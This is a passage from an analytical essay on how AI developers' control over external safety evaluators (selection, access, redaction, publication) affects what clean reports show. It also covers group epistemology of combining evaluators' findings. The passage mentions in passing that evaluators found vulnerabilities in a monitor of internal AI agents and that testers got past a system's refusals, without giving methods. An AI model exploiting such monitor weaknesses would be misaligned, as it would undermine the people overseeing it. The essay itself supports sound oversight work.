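The follow-up discussion also has to be fair. In Anthropic's survey, five of the 16 employees first gave an answer other than the lowest one, and Anthropic followed up only with those five. Afterwards, 15 participants were in the lowest category, and one had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

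If a developer questions only the people who give worrying answers, the results can only become more reassuring, even if everyone is polite and honest. A fairer follow-up would also have asked some of the other 11 why they were so confident.

Each outside evaluator's sealed report should list the tests they ran, the faults they found and the areas they didn't examine. The evaluators can then exchange reports, try to reproduce each other's findings and explain their remaining disagreements. If a fault could already be hurting people, they should report it without waiting for this discussion. Anyone relying on the claim should have access to both the sealed reports and the revised ones.

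The sealed reports preserve whatever independence the evaluators had, so a reader can combine their likelihood ratios or compare their lists of faults. The revised reports are better informed but no longer separate. Suppose A, B and C confer and all settle on a 5% chance of a fault. Geometric pooling gives 5%, while multiplying their opinions from even odds gives about 1 in 7,000, which is absurd because they now share the same information.

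METR did something similar when it published two versions of its February review. One covered Anthropic's report as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended the first version to readers, but it had shown Anthropic a list of its disagreements and then a draft before finishing that version.

Sealing also can't remove a blind spot the evaluators already shared, and it takes time. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for a single round, while SecureBio had four business days with Astra. With so little time before a release, evaluators may only be able to submit sealed reports. They could still hold the discussion after the release, when the developer has to decide whether to keep the system in use.

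## How does the developer's control over evaluators change what their reports show?

Sealed reports stop evaluators from influencing one another, but they don't help much if the developer decides which reports to publish. The developer may also choose the evaluators, what they examine, how long they have and whom they can talk to. Any of these choices can change how strongly a clean report supports the safety claim, even if everything in the report is true.

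### One clean report out of three

In the invented case, a clean report from B lowers the chance of a serious fault from 50% to 28.6%, because B would miss a fault 40% of the time. Suppose the developer instead hires three evaluators as good as B, whose misses are independent, and publishes one clean report without mentioning the other two evaluators. If a fault exists, all three find it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so the developer has at least one clean report to show with probability

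1 − 0.216 = 0.784

A developer that commissions several evaluations can choose to publish only a clean report, meaning one that found no fault. In a simple example, a fault is as likely as not, and the developer commissions three independent evaluations that each have a 40% chance of missing it. If there is a fault, the developer has a 78.4% chance of getting at least one clean report. If there is no fault, it always gets one. When the developer publishes a clean report, the odds of a fault are therefore 0.784 to 1, which is a 44% chance. A reader who sees only that report, and assumes it was the only evaluation, would put the chance at 29%.

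| Evaluators like B that the developer hired | Chance that at least one misses a fault | Chance of a fault, given one published clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 64% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 48.0% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 49.8% |

The developer could get the same effect from a single evaluator by asking for fresh tests until one came back clean.

A developer's veto over publication need not weaken a clean report. If the developer hired only B and would have buried a bad report, B's clean report still has a likelihood ratio of 0.4. The veto matters more when there is no report, because readers can't tell whether the developer hired nobody or hid what B found. The 44% comes from combining a veto with an unknown number of attempts.

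Registering every evaluation in advance removes this problem. Before testing starts, the developer would publish a list with each evaluator's name, the version under test, the question to be answered and the report's due date. A reader who sees three entries and one clean report then knows that two reports are missing.

There may be innocent reasons for that. Suppose one evaluation in five never produces a report, whatever the evaluator would have found, and the developer hides every report of a fault. A report goes missing with probability 0.2 if there is no fault and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 if there is one, a likelihood ratio of 3.4. One clean report and two missing ones therefore multiply the odds by

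0.4 × 3.4 × 3.4 = 4.6

which leaves an 82% chance of a fault. Three published clean reports would leave 6%. A developer with good results now has a strong reason to publish all of them.

In medicine, a complete list of trials has revealed how much published results can differ from the full record. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the US drug regulator's records, which covered 74 trials. According to the published articles, 94% of the trials they reported had positive results, but the regulator had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

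AI developers have no such list. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company that used outside evaluators preferred not to name them, so nobody outside that company can count the missing reports.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Its terms let any participant leave silently before approving the release of its non-public information. This doesn't undermine METR's findings about the four companies, but a reader who wants to generalise to the industry can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

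### How honest evaluators can produce a biased field

Choosing which evaluators to fund can have a similar effect over several years, even if every report is published. In Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner's model in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), scientists study the same question with different methods, some of which happen to favour a company's product. The company funds the scientists who already use those methods, which lets them run more experiments and publish more. Newcomers copy the most productive scientists, so the field drifts towards the company's view, although nobody has faked data or changed their mind for money.

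One historical example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Some researchers judged the drugs by whether they suppressed extra heartbeats, which they did. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs were killing patients.

The same thing could happen to AI evaluators. Suppose half of all systems have a serious fault. In a large field of evaluators, half use methods that find 90% of these faults and half use methods that find 30%. The stronger evaluators then report a fault in 45% of systems and the weaker ones in 15%. If developers rehire only evaluators that reported no serious fault, and newcomers copy the methods of those who remain, 90% of the field will use the weaker methods after five rounds of hiring. The average detection rate falls from 60% to 36%, and the chance that a system has a serious fault despite a clean report from a typical evaluator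 rises from 29% to 39%.

Holman and Bruner also found that independent funding can make the bias worse if it goes to the scientists with the best records, because the company has already improved the records of the scientists it favours by funding them.

It is hard to tell how strong this pressure is among AI evaluators. METR writes that its need for good relationships with companies affected the silent exit option and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the absence of criticism in that report is weaker evidence than usual.

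There is also evidence that developers do not simply reward evaluators for leniency. In May 2026, METR published its criticism of the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, and by August Anthropic was giving METR deeper access than before.

### What OpenAI can decide in its embedded assessments

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire grant narrower access, and they show most of the ways a developer can affect an evaluation before anyone writes a report.

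First, the developer can choose who does the evaluating. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. If a developer knows how good each evaluator is and we don't, it can pick a weak one without our knowing. Evaluators A, B and C miss 40% of faults on average, so a clean report from one picked at random would leave a 28.6% chance of a fault. If the developer had quietly picked C, the chance would actually be 41.2%. There is little sign that OpenAI chooses organizations this way, and even thezvi, who criticises the terms at length, calls the organizations credible partners.

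An evaluator's scope can matter as much as its skill. If A may look at only two thirds of the places where a fault could be, its detection rate drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the same as B's. The rate drops further if the developer knows where faults are likely and excludes those places. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is less extensive than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. But METR sets its own priorities within the single training run the assessment covers, so OpenAI can't steer it away from an awkward result there.

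OpenAI says that assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. METR had said that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to an employee's.

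Time limits can make even a very good evaluator miss many faults. Suppose A finds 90% of faults in 20 business days, with the same chance of finding a given fault each day. In four days, the time SecureBio had with Astra, A would find only 37%, and its clean report would leave a 38.7% chance of a fault instead of 9.1%. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027. METR's researchers initially had two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and got six in total only because OpenAI invited them back twice.

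Critics have objected most to the limits on evaluators talking to staff. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She argued that interviews help evaluators find their own blind spots.

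Restricting B's access to staff could make a large difference. Suppose B would miss 40% of faults by itself, but for half of those, some employee knows about the fault and would mention it in a private conversation. If B can talk freely to staff, the chance of a fault after a clean report is 16.7%. If the employees who know are not on the approved list and won't speak with OpenAI involved, the chance is 28.6%.

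OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. thezvi thinks the firings, justified or not, could discourage other employees from talking. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, described auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that fell well short of what Altman had already promised.

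OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. Both sides could be right about the facts, because access can be deep enough to test Apollo's four claims and still too narrow to reveal a problem that nobody thought to include in them.

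Payment is less of a concern with METR than with many evaluators. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and tokens. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it could afford to lose a client. But it could not do this work without access, so developers still have some of the influence that a fee would give them.

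According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence. But the possibility of a sale that large could influence an evaluator more than any fee, and a rule against paying evaluators based on their results might not cover it.

### Who decides what the public reads

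Evaluators' publication rights have improved since METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, though not steadily. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that confidentiality agreements covered all of that early work. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it asked people not to call the work an audit.

| Evaluation | What the developer could remove | Could evaluators disclose the removal? |
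|---|---|---|
| METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Everything | No right to disclose findings |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Non-public information about the company | Yes, and METR did so when it judged the redactions highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Sensitive information in a broad summary | No |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on it |
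| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions |

The last column matters because a hidden redaction can make a bad report look clean. Suppose B misses a fault with probability 0.4, and the developer has a 50% chance of removing any fault B finds from the public version. If the system has a fault, the public report looks clean with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so it is no stronger evidence than C's. If B can mark every removal, a clean report with no marks keeps its original ratio of 0.4.

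After their three-week pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not say what the company had redacted, although they had been able to do so in some previous evaluations and expected more transparency in future ones. According to the broadcaster CNA, each organization sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary.

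The summary disclosed that METR and Redwood had found several new vulnerabilities, so OpenAI did not use its rights to hide that they existed. Readers still can't tell how serious the omitted material was. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this. The pilot therefore provides outside evidence that the old system had faults, but only OpenAI's own statement supports the claim that the new system doesn't have them.

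METR's November report on Anthropic had better terms but much heavier redactions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a METR passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic also withheld a small amount of information from METR itself, and about 15 staff interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

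METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. A German repost of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's account of the redactions. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can see one public measure of the doubling: scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also reported no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. That finding is probably more alarming, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received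 more detailed information, so readers without that information have reason to treat this conclusion as tentative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details behind the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

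The roadmap argument is serious, since publishing a faster way to build AI could do more harm than an unverifiable report. But it supports many of the same redactions as commercial secrecy, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided any particular case. It's also unclear which results Anthropic would have liked to hide. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Evidence of rapid progress might please investors as much as it alarms regulators.

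A second evaluator could read METR's report on Anthropic with and without redactions and say whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. Anthropic gave METR (2025) both versions of its drafts when METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk. thezvi goes further and wants Congress to subpoena the full text.

### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict what evaluators see and publish. Evaluators work with several competing companies, so developers worry that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. In the summer pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied the evaluators on site, and the evaluators used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

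Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that held unreleased models from four companies would be a more attractive target than any one of those companies.

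Some findings are dangerous to publish no matter who owns them. UK AISI summarises the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* as recommending that evaluators state clearly what they intended to test and how, but withhold sensitive details such as data on chemical or biological hazards and insights into jailbreaks. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because later models may be trained on them.

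Evaluators need to keep some tests secret from the developer, because a developer that sees the questions beforehand can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers also want to protect their systems. An evaluator working on the developer's computers may get better access to the model but find it harder to keep its tests private.

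These arguments support secure rooms, background checks and redaction of dangerous details. They give much weaker support to a rule that stops evaluators from saying whether the developer removed anything. METR found that some redactions at Anthropic were hard to describe without revealing the secret, but a statement such as "Anthropic removed evidence that affected this conclusion" would rarely reveal much. Security concerns also don't justify letting a developer withdraw from an assessment without anyone knowing.

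### Which powers each remedy would remove

The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum covers more of these powers than any other current proposal. In addition to rules on ownership and payment, its signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. Redaction would have a time limit and could protect only trade secrets, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Evaluators could take their findings directly to the company's board, would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and would keep their funding even if the company disliked the results.

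The letter is not binding. Its signatories want such conditions to become standard and enforceable, and they give the terms in AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, as one example. They cite METR's *Frontier Risk Report* among the early uses of AEF-1. That assessment allowed silent exits, so readers should check an evaluation's actual terms even when it refers to the standard.

Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organization from evaluating it, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This is useful because readers can take the refusal into account, as they can a missing report on a public register.

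Other proposals would make the limits of an evaluation easier to see. One defines three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send a model messages and get minimal information about it, and at the highest they can examine its inner workings and get comprehensive information. Another defines four AI Assurance Levels, which run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Either kind of label would make it harder to present a brief outside test as a thorough investigation, though it wouldn't force a developer to grant more access.

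Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But the Forum is an industry body, so developers acting together might still favour lenient methods. Holman and Bruner's result suggests that the fund should also avoid awarding money mainly on the basis of past contracts. It could instead test whether applicants can find planted faults.

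Governments can require developers to have their AI assessed. Illinois has passed an audit law for AI developers, while the White House accord that OpenAI and other companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI said in its November announcement, quoted by ITPro, that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. Such political pressure may be enough to get companies to let evaluators in, but a company can interpret a voluntary promise for itself, as the argument over "employee-like access" shows.

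| Remedy | Power it removes or weakens | What the developer might still control |
|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | Hiding unwelcome reports | Choice of evaluator, scope and access |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Payment by result, retaliation, narrow access, control of staff contact, unlimited redaction | Which independent evaluators to invite |
| Apollo's terms with OpenAI | Redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, hiding a refusal to confirm | Scope, and which staff are on the list |
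| Access and assurance levels | Presenting a shallow evaluation as a deep one | The level it agrees to |
| Pooled fund | One company's control over fees | Access, and perhaps the fund's rules |
| Legal duty to have an audit | Refusing any assessment | Whatever the law leaves open |
| White House accord | Refusing, at some political cost | Nearly everything else |

The letter's five conditions do not include a public register. Embedded evaluators who could publish freely would hardly need one, because the developer couldn't suppress their reports. But the developer might also hire contractors on ordinary confidential terms and publish only the results that show no problems, so a register would have to include those contractors too. An entry listing a name, a version, a question and a due date would reveal very little that a competitor could use.

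## Can a group of evaluators be justified in a conclusion that no member could defend alone?

A public register would tell readers which evaluations a developer had commissioned, but someone would still have to combine the results. Suppose a developer claims that a new system is safe enough to release because it gives novices no serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the developer's monitors catch most other misuse. A biology team, a cyber team and a monitoring team each check one part of this claim and report no problems. No team has the expertise to check another's work. If the overall claim is justified, it isn't obvious who has the justification.

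Defending a claim is different from being justified in believing it. To defend the overall claim alone, the biologists would need evidence for all three parts, and they have evidence for only one. But they may have good reason to trust the other two teams, which could justify them in believing the whole claim. Philosophers disagree about the extent to which trust in others can justify a belief, and about whether a group can be justified when its members aren't.

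The case is harder when one team knows something relevant that it can't share. While working for another company, the biology team learned that the monitoring software both companies use stops recording under heavy load. The monitoring team tested it only under light load. The biology team's contract with the other company forbids it from telling anyone, and its report is honest because it covers only biology. The secret removes much of the reason to think the monitors will catch misuse, though it doesn't show that they will miss it. That makes it a defeater for the overall claim. All three parts of the claim have to be true, so the clean reports on biology and cyberattacks can't make up for the doubt about the monitors.

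### Counting justified members

On a summative view, a group is justified in believing something if most or all of its members are. The view is simple, and it rules out a group having a justification that none of its members has. One objection is that when specialists each check a different part, there may be no member who is justified in believing the overall conclusion, however well the parts are checked. A defender can reply that each specialist is justified in believing it by trusting the others.

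Trust doesn't help with an example that Jennifer Lackey discusses in her 2021 book *The Epistemology of Groups*. Each of 100 museum guards justifiably believes that one of the guards is planning to steal a painting. Guards 1 to 20 have evidence that only Albert is planning it, guards 21 to 40 have evidence that only Bernard is, and so on. Lackey thinks the group isn't justified in believing that one of the guards is planning a theft, because the members' reasons contradict one another.

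*Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief* (Silva, 2017) gives a smaller version. Three detectives investigate whether a painting was stolen. The only possible thieves are three men named Hank, and each detective has strong evidence against a different one. They tell each other only that their evidence points to a theft, so they agree that the painting was stolen. Silva argues that their total evidence doesn't support this conclusion.

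Whether that is right depends on how the evidence conflicts. Suppose the probability of a theft is 50% before any evidence comes in, and the three men are equally likely to be the thief. Each detective's evidence would turn up 90% of the time if his own suspect was the thief, 5% of the time if there was no theft, and 0.5% of the time if one of the other two men was the thief. Each detective is then 86% confident that there was a theft. But if the three pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given what happened, the probability of a theft given all three is only 15%. If the 0.5% were 5%, that probability would be 95%, even though the detectives still suspected different men.

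Two evaluation teams could agree that a system is safe but have conflicting reasons. One team might call it safe because nobody on the team could get past its refusals, while the other got past them easily but found the answers useless to a novice. The second team's success undermines the first team's reason, so the two reports together support the safety claim little more than the second does alone.

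Lackey has another version in which the guards' reasons don't contradict each other. Each guard justifiably believes that a man stole the painting, but each guard's reason is undermined by something another guard knows. The secret about the monitors works this way. The cyber and monitoring teams are still justified in trusting the clean reports, and the biology team isn't. The group is justified if that requires only most of its members to be justified, but not if it requires all of them. Neither answer depends on how badly the secret damages the monitoring result.

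### Reasons that a group accepts together

In her 1989 book *On Social Facts*, Margaret Gilbert argued that people can form a "plural subject". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes this idea as a possible foundation for the study of group knowledge. For Gilbert, a group believes a claim if its members have jointly committed to believing it as a body, whatever they think in private. In 1994 Frederick Schmitt applied a similar idea to justification. Roughly, a group is justified in a belief if it holds that belief for a good reason that its members would openly accept together as the group's reason.

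This works well for a jury that has heard inadmissible hearsay. The hearsay may give every juror good reason to think the defendant guilty. But the jury has no right to use it, so the jury as a group may not be justified in believing the defendant guilty, even though each juror is.

Lackey objects that a group could protect its beliefs by refusing to accept evidence against them. In one of her examples, the tobacco company Philip Morris ignores its members' evidence about the dangers of smoking. If only jointly accepted reasons count, that evidence can't affect what the company is justified in believing. Later defenders of joint acceptance reply that outsiders can legitimately expect a group to consider certain evidence, and that the group can't strengthen its justification by leaving that evidence out.

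The contract prevents the three evaluation teams from jointly accepting the secret as a reason for doubt. If they have jointly accepted the three clean reports as their reason for the overall claim, then on the simple version of this view they are justified. The hearsay rule also excludes relevant evidence, but it doesn't support this result. Courts exclude hearsay largely because it is unreliable, while the contract excludes the secret to protect a company's business. Excluding evidence for commercial reasons doesn't give anyone a better reason to think the system is safe.

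### A reliable way of combining beliefs

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines process reliabilism as the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process. In 2014, Alvin Goldman extended this view to groups under the name social process reliabilism. On his account, a group belief's justification depends on both the members' beliefs and the process that turns them into a group belief. That process should tend to produce a true group belief if the members' beliefs are true. Other things being equal, a group is better justified in believing a claim when a larger share of its members are justified in believing it.

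The view is attractive for large organisations. Nobody at an aircraft manufacturer understands every test, but the company could still have a procedure that rarely approves an unsafe aircraft. The main objection again comes from the museum guards case, in which all 100 guards are justified in believing that one of them is planning a theft, so counting justified members gives the group the highest possible score. A reliabilist could reply that a good process would check whether the guards' reasons conflict before combining their beliefs.

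The secret shows that the reliability of the process depends on how we describe it. Suppose 100 systems each get three clean reports. For 90 of them, no evaluator has a secret reason for doubt, and 2% of those systems are unsafe. For the other ten, an evaluator does have such a reason, and half are unsafe. If we accept the claim whenever all three reports are clean, we are right 93% of the time, which looks fairly reliable. But this system is one of the ten, and for those the same process is right only half the time. Reliabilists call the difficulty of choosing the right description the generality problem.

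Reliabilists often add that a justified believer must have no defeater. To apply this to groups, they must say whether one member's defeater counts as the group's.

As a remedy, the developer could ask every evaluator whether it knows of any reason to doubt the overall claim, including reasons it can't share. If evaluators were free to answer honestly, each of the 90 systems without secret doubts would be 98% likely to be safe, and the developer would know to investigate the other ten.

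### Lackey's two conditions

Lackey thinks that a group's justification should depend on its members' beliefs, but that counting those beliefs is not enough. She requires two things:

1. A significant percentage of the operative members (those with a role in settling what the group believes) are justified in believing the claim, and their reasons fit together.
2. If the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, as their duties to inquire require, the evidence would still make the claim probable enough.

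The guards with different suspects fail the first condition, and the guards whose evidence undermines one another's fail the second. The second condition also covers evidence that members should have looked for. In an example that Silva adapts from Lackey, three detectives spend only ten minutes investigating the possible theft of a painting, and each finds strong evidence that someone stole it. In five more minutes they would have learned that the curator had moved it for an exhibition. They knew that further evidence would be easy to get and could matter, so the evidence they have doesn't justify the group in believing that there was a theft.

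After a short evaluation, a developer's safety claim can lack justification even though the evaluators met their duties. If the developer allowed the three teams only an afternoon, they may have done everything they could, and the developer should have obtained more evidence. But if the teams had a month and stopped after an afternoon, they failed to look for evidence they should have had.

Silva objects to the first condition because a group can respond well to its evidence even when its members don't. For example, each evaluator might privately believe that a system is safe out of loyalty to the developer, while the report they agree on follows carefully from their tests. Koscholke goes further with a case in which a group knows something that none of its members believes. Lackey could reply that a group is fragile if nobody in it believes the conclusion for good reasons, because its members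 might not notice when the evidence changes. That is a good reason to worry about such a group, but it doesn't show that its present report is unjustified.

Silva also objects to judging a group by what would happen if its members disclosed everything, because disclosure can change the facts. Suppose a team claims that nobody else knows how to trigger a dangerous fault. Telling the other teams how to trigger it would make the claim false, but the team may be justified in making the claim now.

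Silva's own account doesn't require the members to believe the claim. The group needs a sufficient reason for it, and the total evidence held by enough of its operative members must not undermine that reason. The group must also be epistemically responsible in relying on that reason, so a group that investigates carelessly can still lack justification.

On Lackey's account, the secret means the three teams aren't justified in the overall claim, because full disclosure would reveal the problem with the monitoring software. The contract doesn't change this, because a legal duty to keep quiet isn't a reason to ignore evidence. Silva's account gives the same answer if evidence held by only one team counts, as his detective cases suggest. A team can lack justification without deserving blame, so this answer doesn't imply that the cyber team, which couldn't have known about the problem, is at fault.

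### Knowledge spread across a division of labour

In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird argues that a group can know something even if no member knows the whole of it. It can do so if its structure produces statements, has ways of making them likely to be true, and uses them in further action or inquiry. The members don't need to share the same beliefs, because a division of labour can bind them into a group. Bird draws on Émile Durkheim's sociology and on research into distributed cognition, in which people and tools share the work of thinking.

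A standard example of distributed cognition comes from Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on a US Navy ship. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another recorded them, and another plotted the ship's position. The plotted position depended on all of them, and none could have defended it without relying on the others.

Bird allows that a scientific community can know a result everyone has forgotten, as long as people could still find it in a journal. Lackey objects that a group should be able to act on what it knows, which is hard when everyone has forgotten it. She also argues that Bird's account has trouble with cases where members have evidence against what the group supposedly knows. Defenders reply that groups act on their knowledge differently from individuals, and that accounts of how such evidence defeats an individual's knowledge can be adapted for groups.

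Bird's account fits the three evaluation teams as long as nothing is kept secret, since each team does its part and the results feed into a decision about release. But once the contract stops a serious doubt from reaching anyone who could act on it, the structure has failed at part of its job. Even if the system is safe, the group probably doesn't know that it is. *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’* warns that holding only individuals responsible for a collaboration's failures can leave faults in its communication unfixed. Here, the developer could replace every evaluator and still have the same problem if the new ones signed similar contracts.

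| View | What the group needs | All reports clean, no secret | All reports clean, one secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summative | Most or all members justified | Justified, if trust can justify the members | Depends on whether two teams out of three are enough |
| Joint acceptance | A good reason that members accept together | Justified, if they accept the reports together | Still justified, unless the group ought to consider the secret |
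| Social process reliabilism | Justified members and a reliable way of combining their beliefs | Justified, if the process is reliable | Depends on how we describe the process |
| Lackey | Justified members and pooled evidence that supports the claim | Justified, if trust can justify the members | Not justified |
| Silva | A sufficient reason, not undermined by members' evidence, and a responsible response to it | Justified, if the group investigated responsibly | Probably not justified |
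| Bird | A working structure that promotes truth | May know, if the claim is true | Probably doesn't know |

### Members or witnesses?

The table assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the three teams form a group. If each sends a sealed report to the developer and never talks to the others, they have made no joint commitment, so Gilbert would find no group belief. Bird could point to their division of labour, but the developer assigned the work and draws the conclusion. It is probably more accurate to call the teams witnesses and ask whether the developer is justified.

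On Lackey's account, one member's evidence can defeat the group's justification, but a witness's unspoken evidence normally can't defeat someone else's. If a stranger knows that a train is cancelled, a passenger who checked the timetable can still be justified in expecting it. The developer may likewise be justified in its claim if it had no way of learning about the software problem and asked the evaluators the right questions. Its justification is weaker if it never asked whether they had other reasons for doubt.

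It also matters whose secret it is. Suppose the developer's own engineers had discovered the problem and told the biology team in confidence. The staff who wrote the safety claim might never have heard about it, but the defeater would still be known within the developer's organisation. On Lackey's account, the developer would not be justified if the engineers count as operative members. On a simple joint acceptance account, it might still be justified, the same result that makes the Philip Morris example uncomfortable.

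Evaluators can become a group by conferring and publishing a joint conclusion. They then risk the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on the reasons contradict the majority vote on the conclusion. They also take responsibility for the whole claim, so the biology team could honestly sign its own report but not a joint statement that the system is safe. Its refusal to sign would warn readers without revealing the secret, although a strict contract might forbid even that.

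### Trusting people who have the evidence

Most people who rely on a safety claim are outside the group of evaluators and can't inspect any of the evidence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that they can still believe the claim rationally, as long as they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. On this view, a layperson's evidence is about the expert and adds nothing to the case for the claim itself. A minister who endorses a safety claim only because an evaluator did therefore doesn't strengthen that case.

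Hardwig argues that scientists depend on one another in the same way. His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a particle beam produced "charmed" particles. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then analysed more than two million photographs, made measurements on 300,000 interesting events and found 47 involving charmed particles. No single person could have done all this, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a particular number in the paper.

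Hardwig illustrates the structure of such work with a chain of five people. A and B each know one thing. C takes A's word and draws a further conclusion. D relies on both B and C to reach the final conclusion, and E trusts D. None of the five has all the evidence, so Hardwig offers two possibilities. Either D and E can know the conclusion "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it, and D and E should say "we know" instead of "I know".

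Hardwig leaves the choice to his readers. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) tries to explain how trust in such cases can ground an individual's justification and knowledge. In *Collective and extended knowledge*, Faulkner (2022) connects the two possibilities by describing how an individual's knowledge of something can depend on a collective's knowledge of it. Either option would let a reader rely on the three evaluation teams without being able to repeat their work.

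But in the chain, D has to know both what B and C report and that their conclusions together support the final one. In the invented case, nobody has yet shown that the three teams' conclusions together support the safety claim. Their clean reports would do little to support that claim if the system's greatest danger was one that no team examined, such as its ability to sabotage the developer's own research.

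Hardwig thinks that a layperson should usually defer to someone they recognise as an expert, because the layperson can't tell whether an objection that seems good really is. He allows some exceptions, such as when the layperson suspects that the expert has an interest in the answer, is lying, won't admit a mistake, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to social pressure. He thinks these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments themselves and will find out if a colleague is biased.

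That reassurance is weaker for AI evaluations. A physicist on the 99-author team expected another group to improve greatly on the team's measurement within three years. But if a developer redacts the main evidence behind an evaluator's report, other experts can't check the report either, so they have nearly as much reason as the public to ask who paid for the work and who could change the report.

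### How a novice can choose between experts

If experts disagree and a layperson can't tell which is best, Hardwig sees no rational way to choose between them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He accepts that a novice lacks the experts' own reasons, but thinks that the novice may have other reasons for trusting one expert over another. He discusses five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give
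- agreement from other experts
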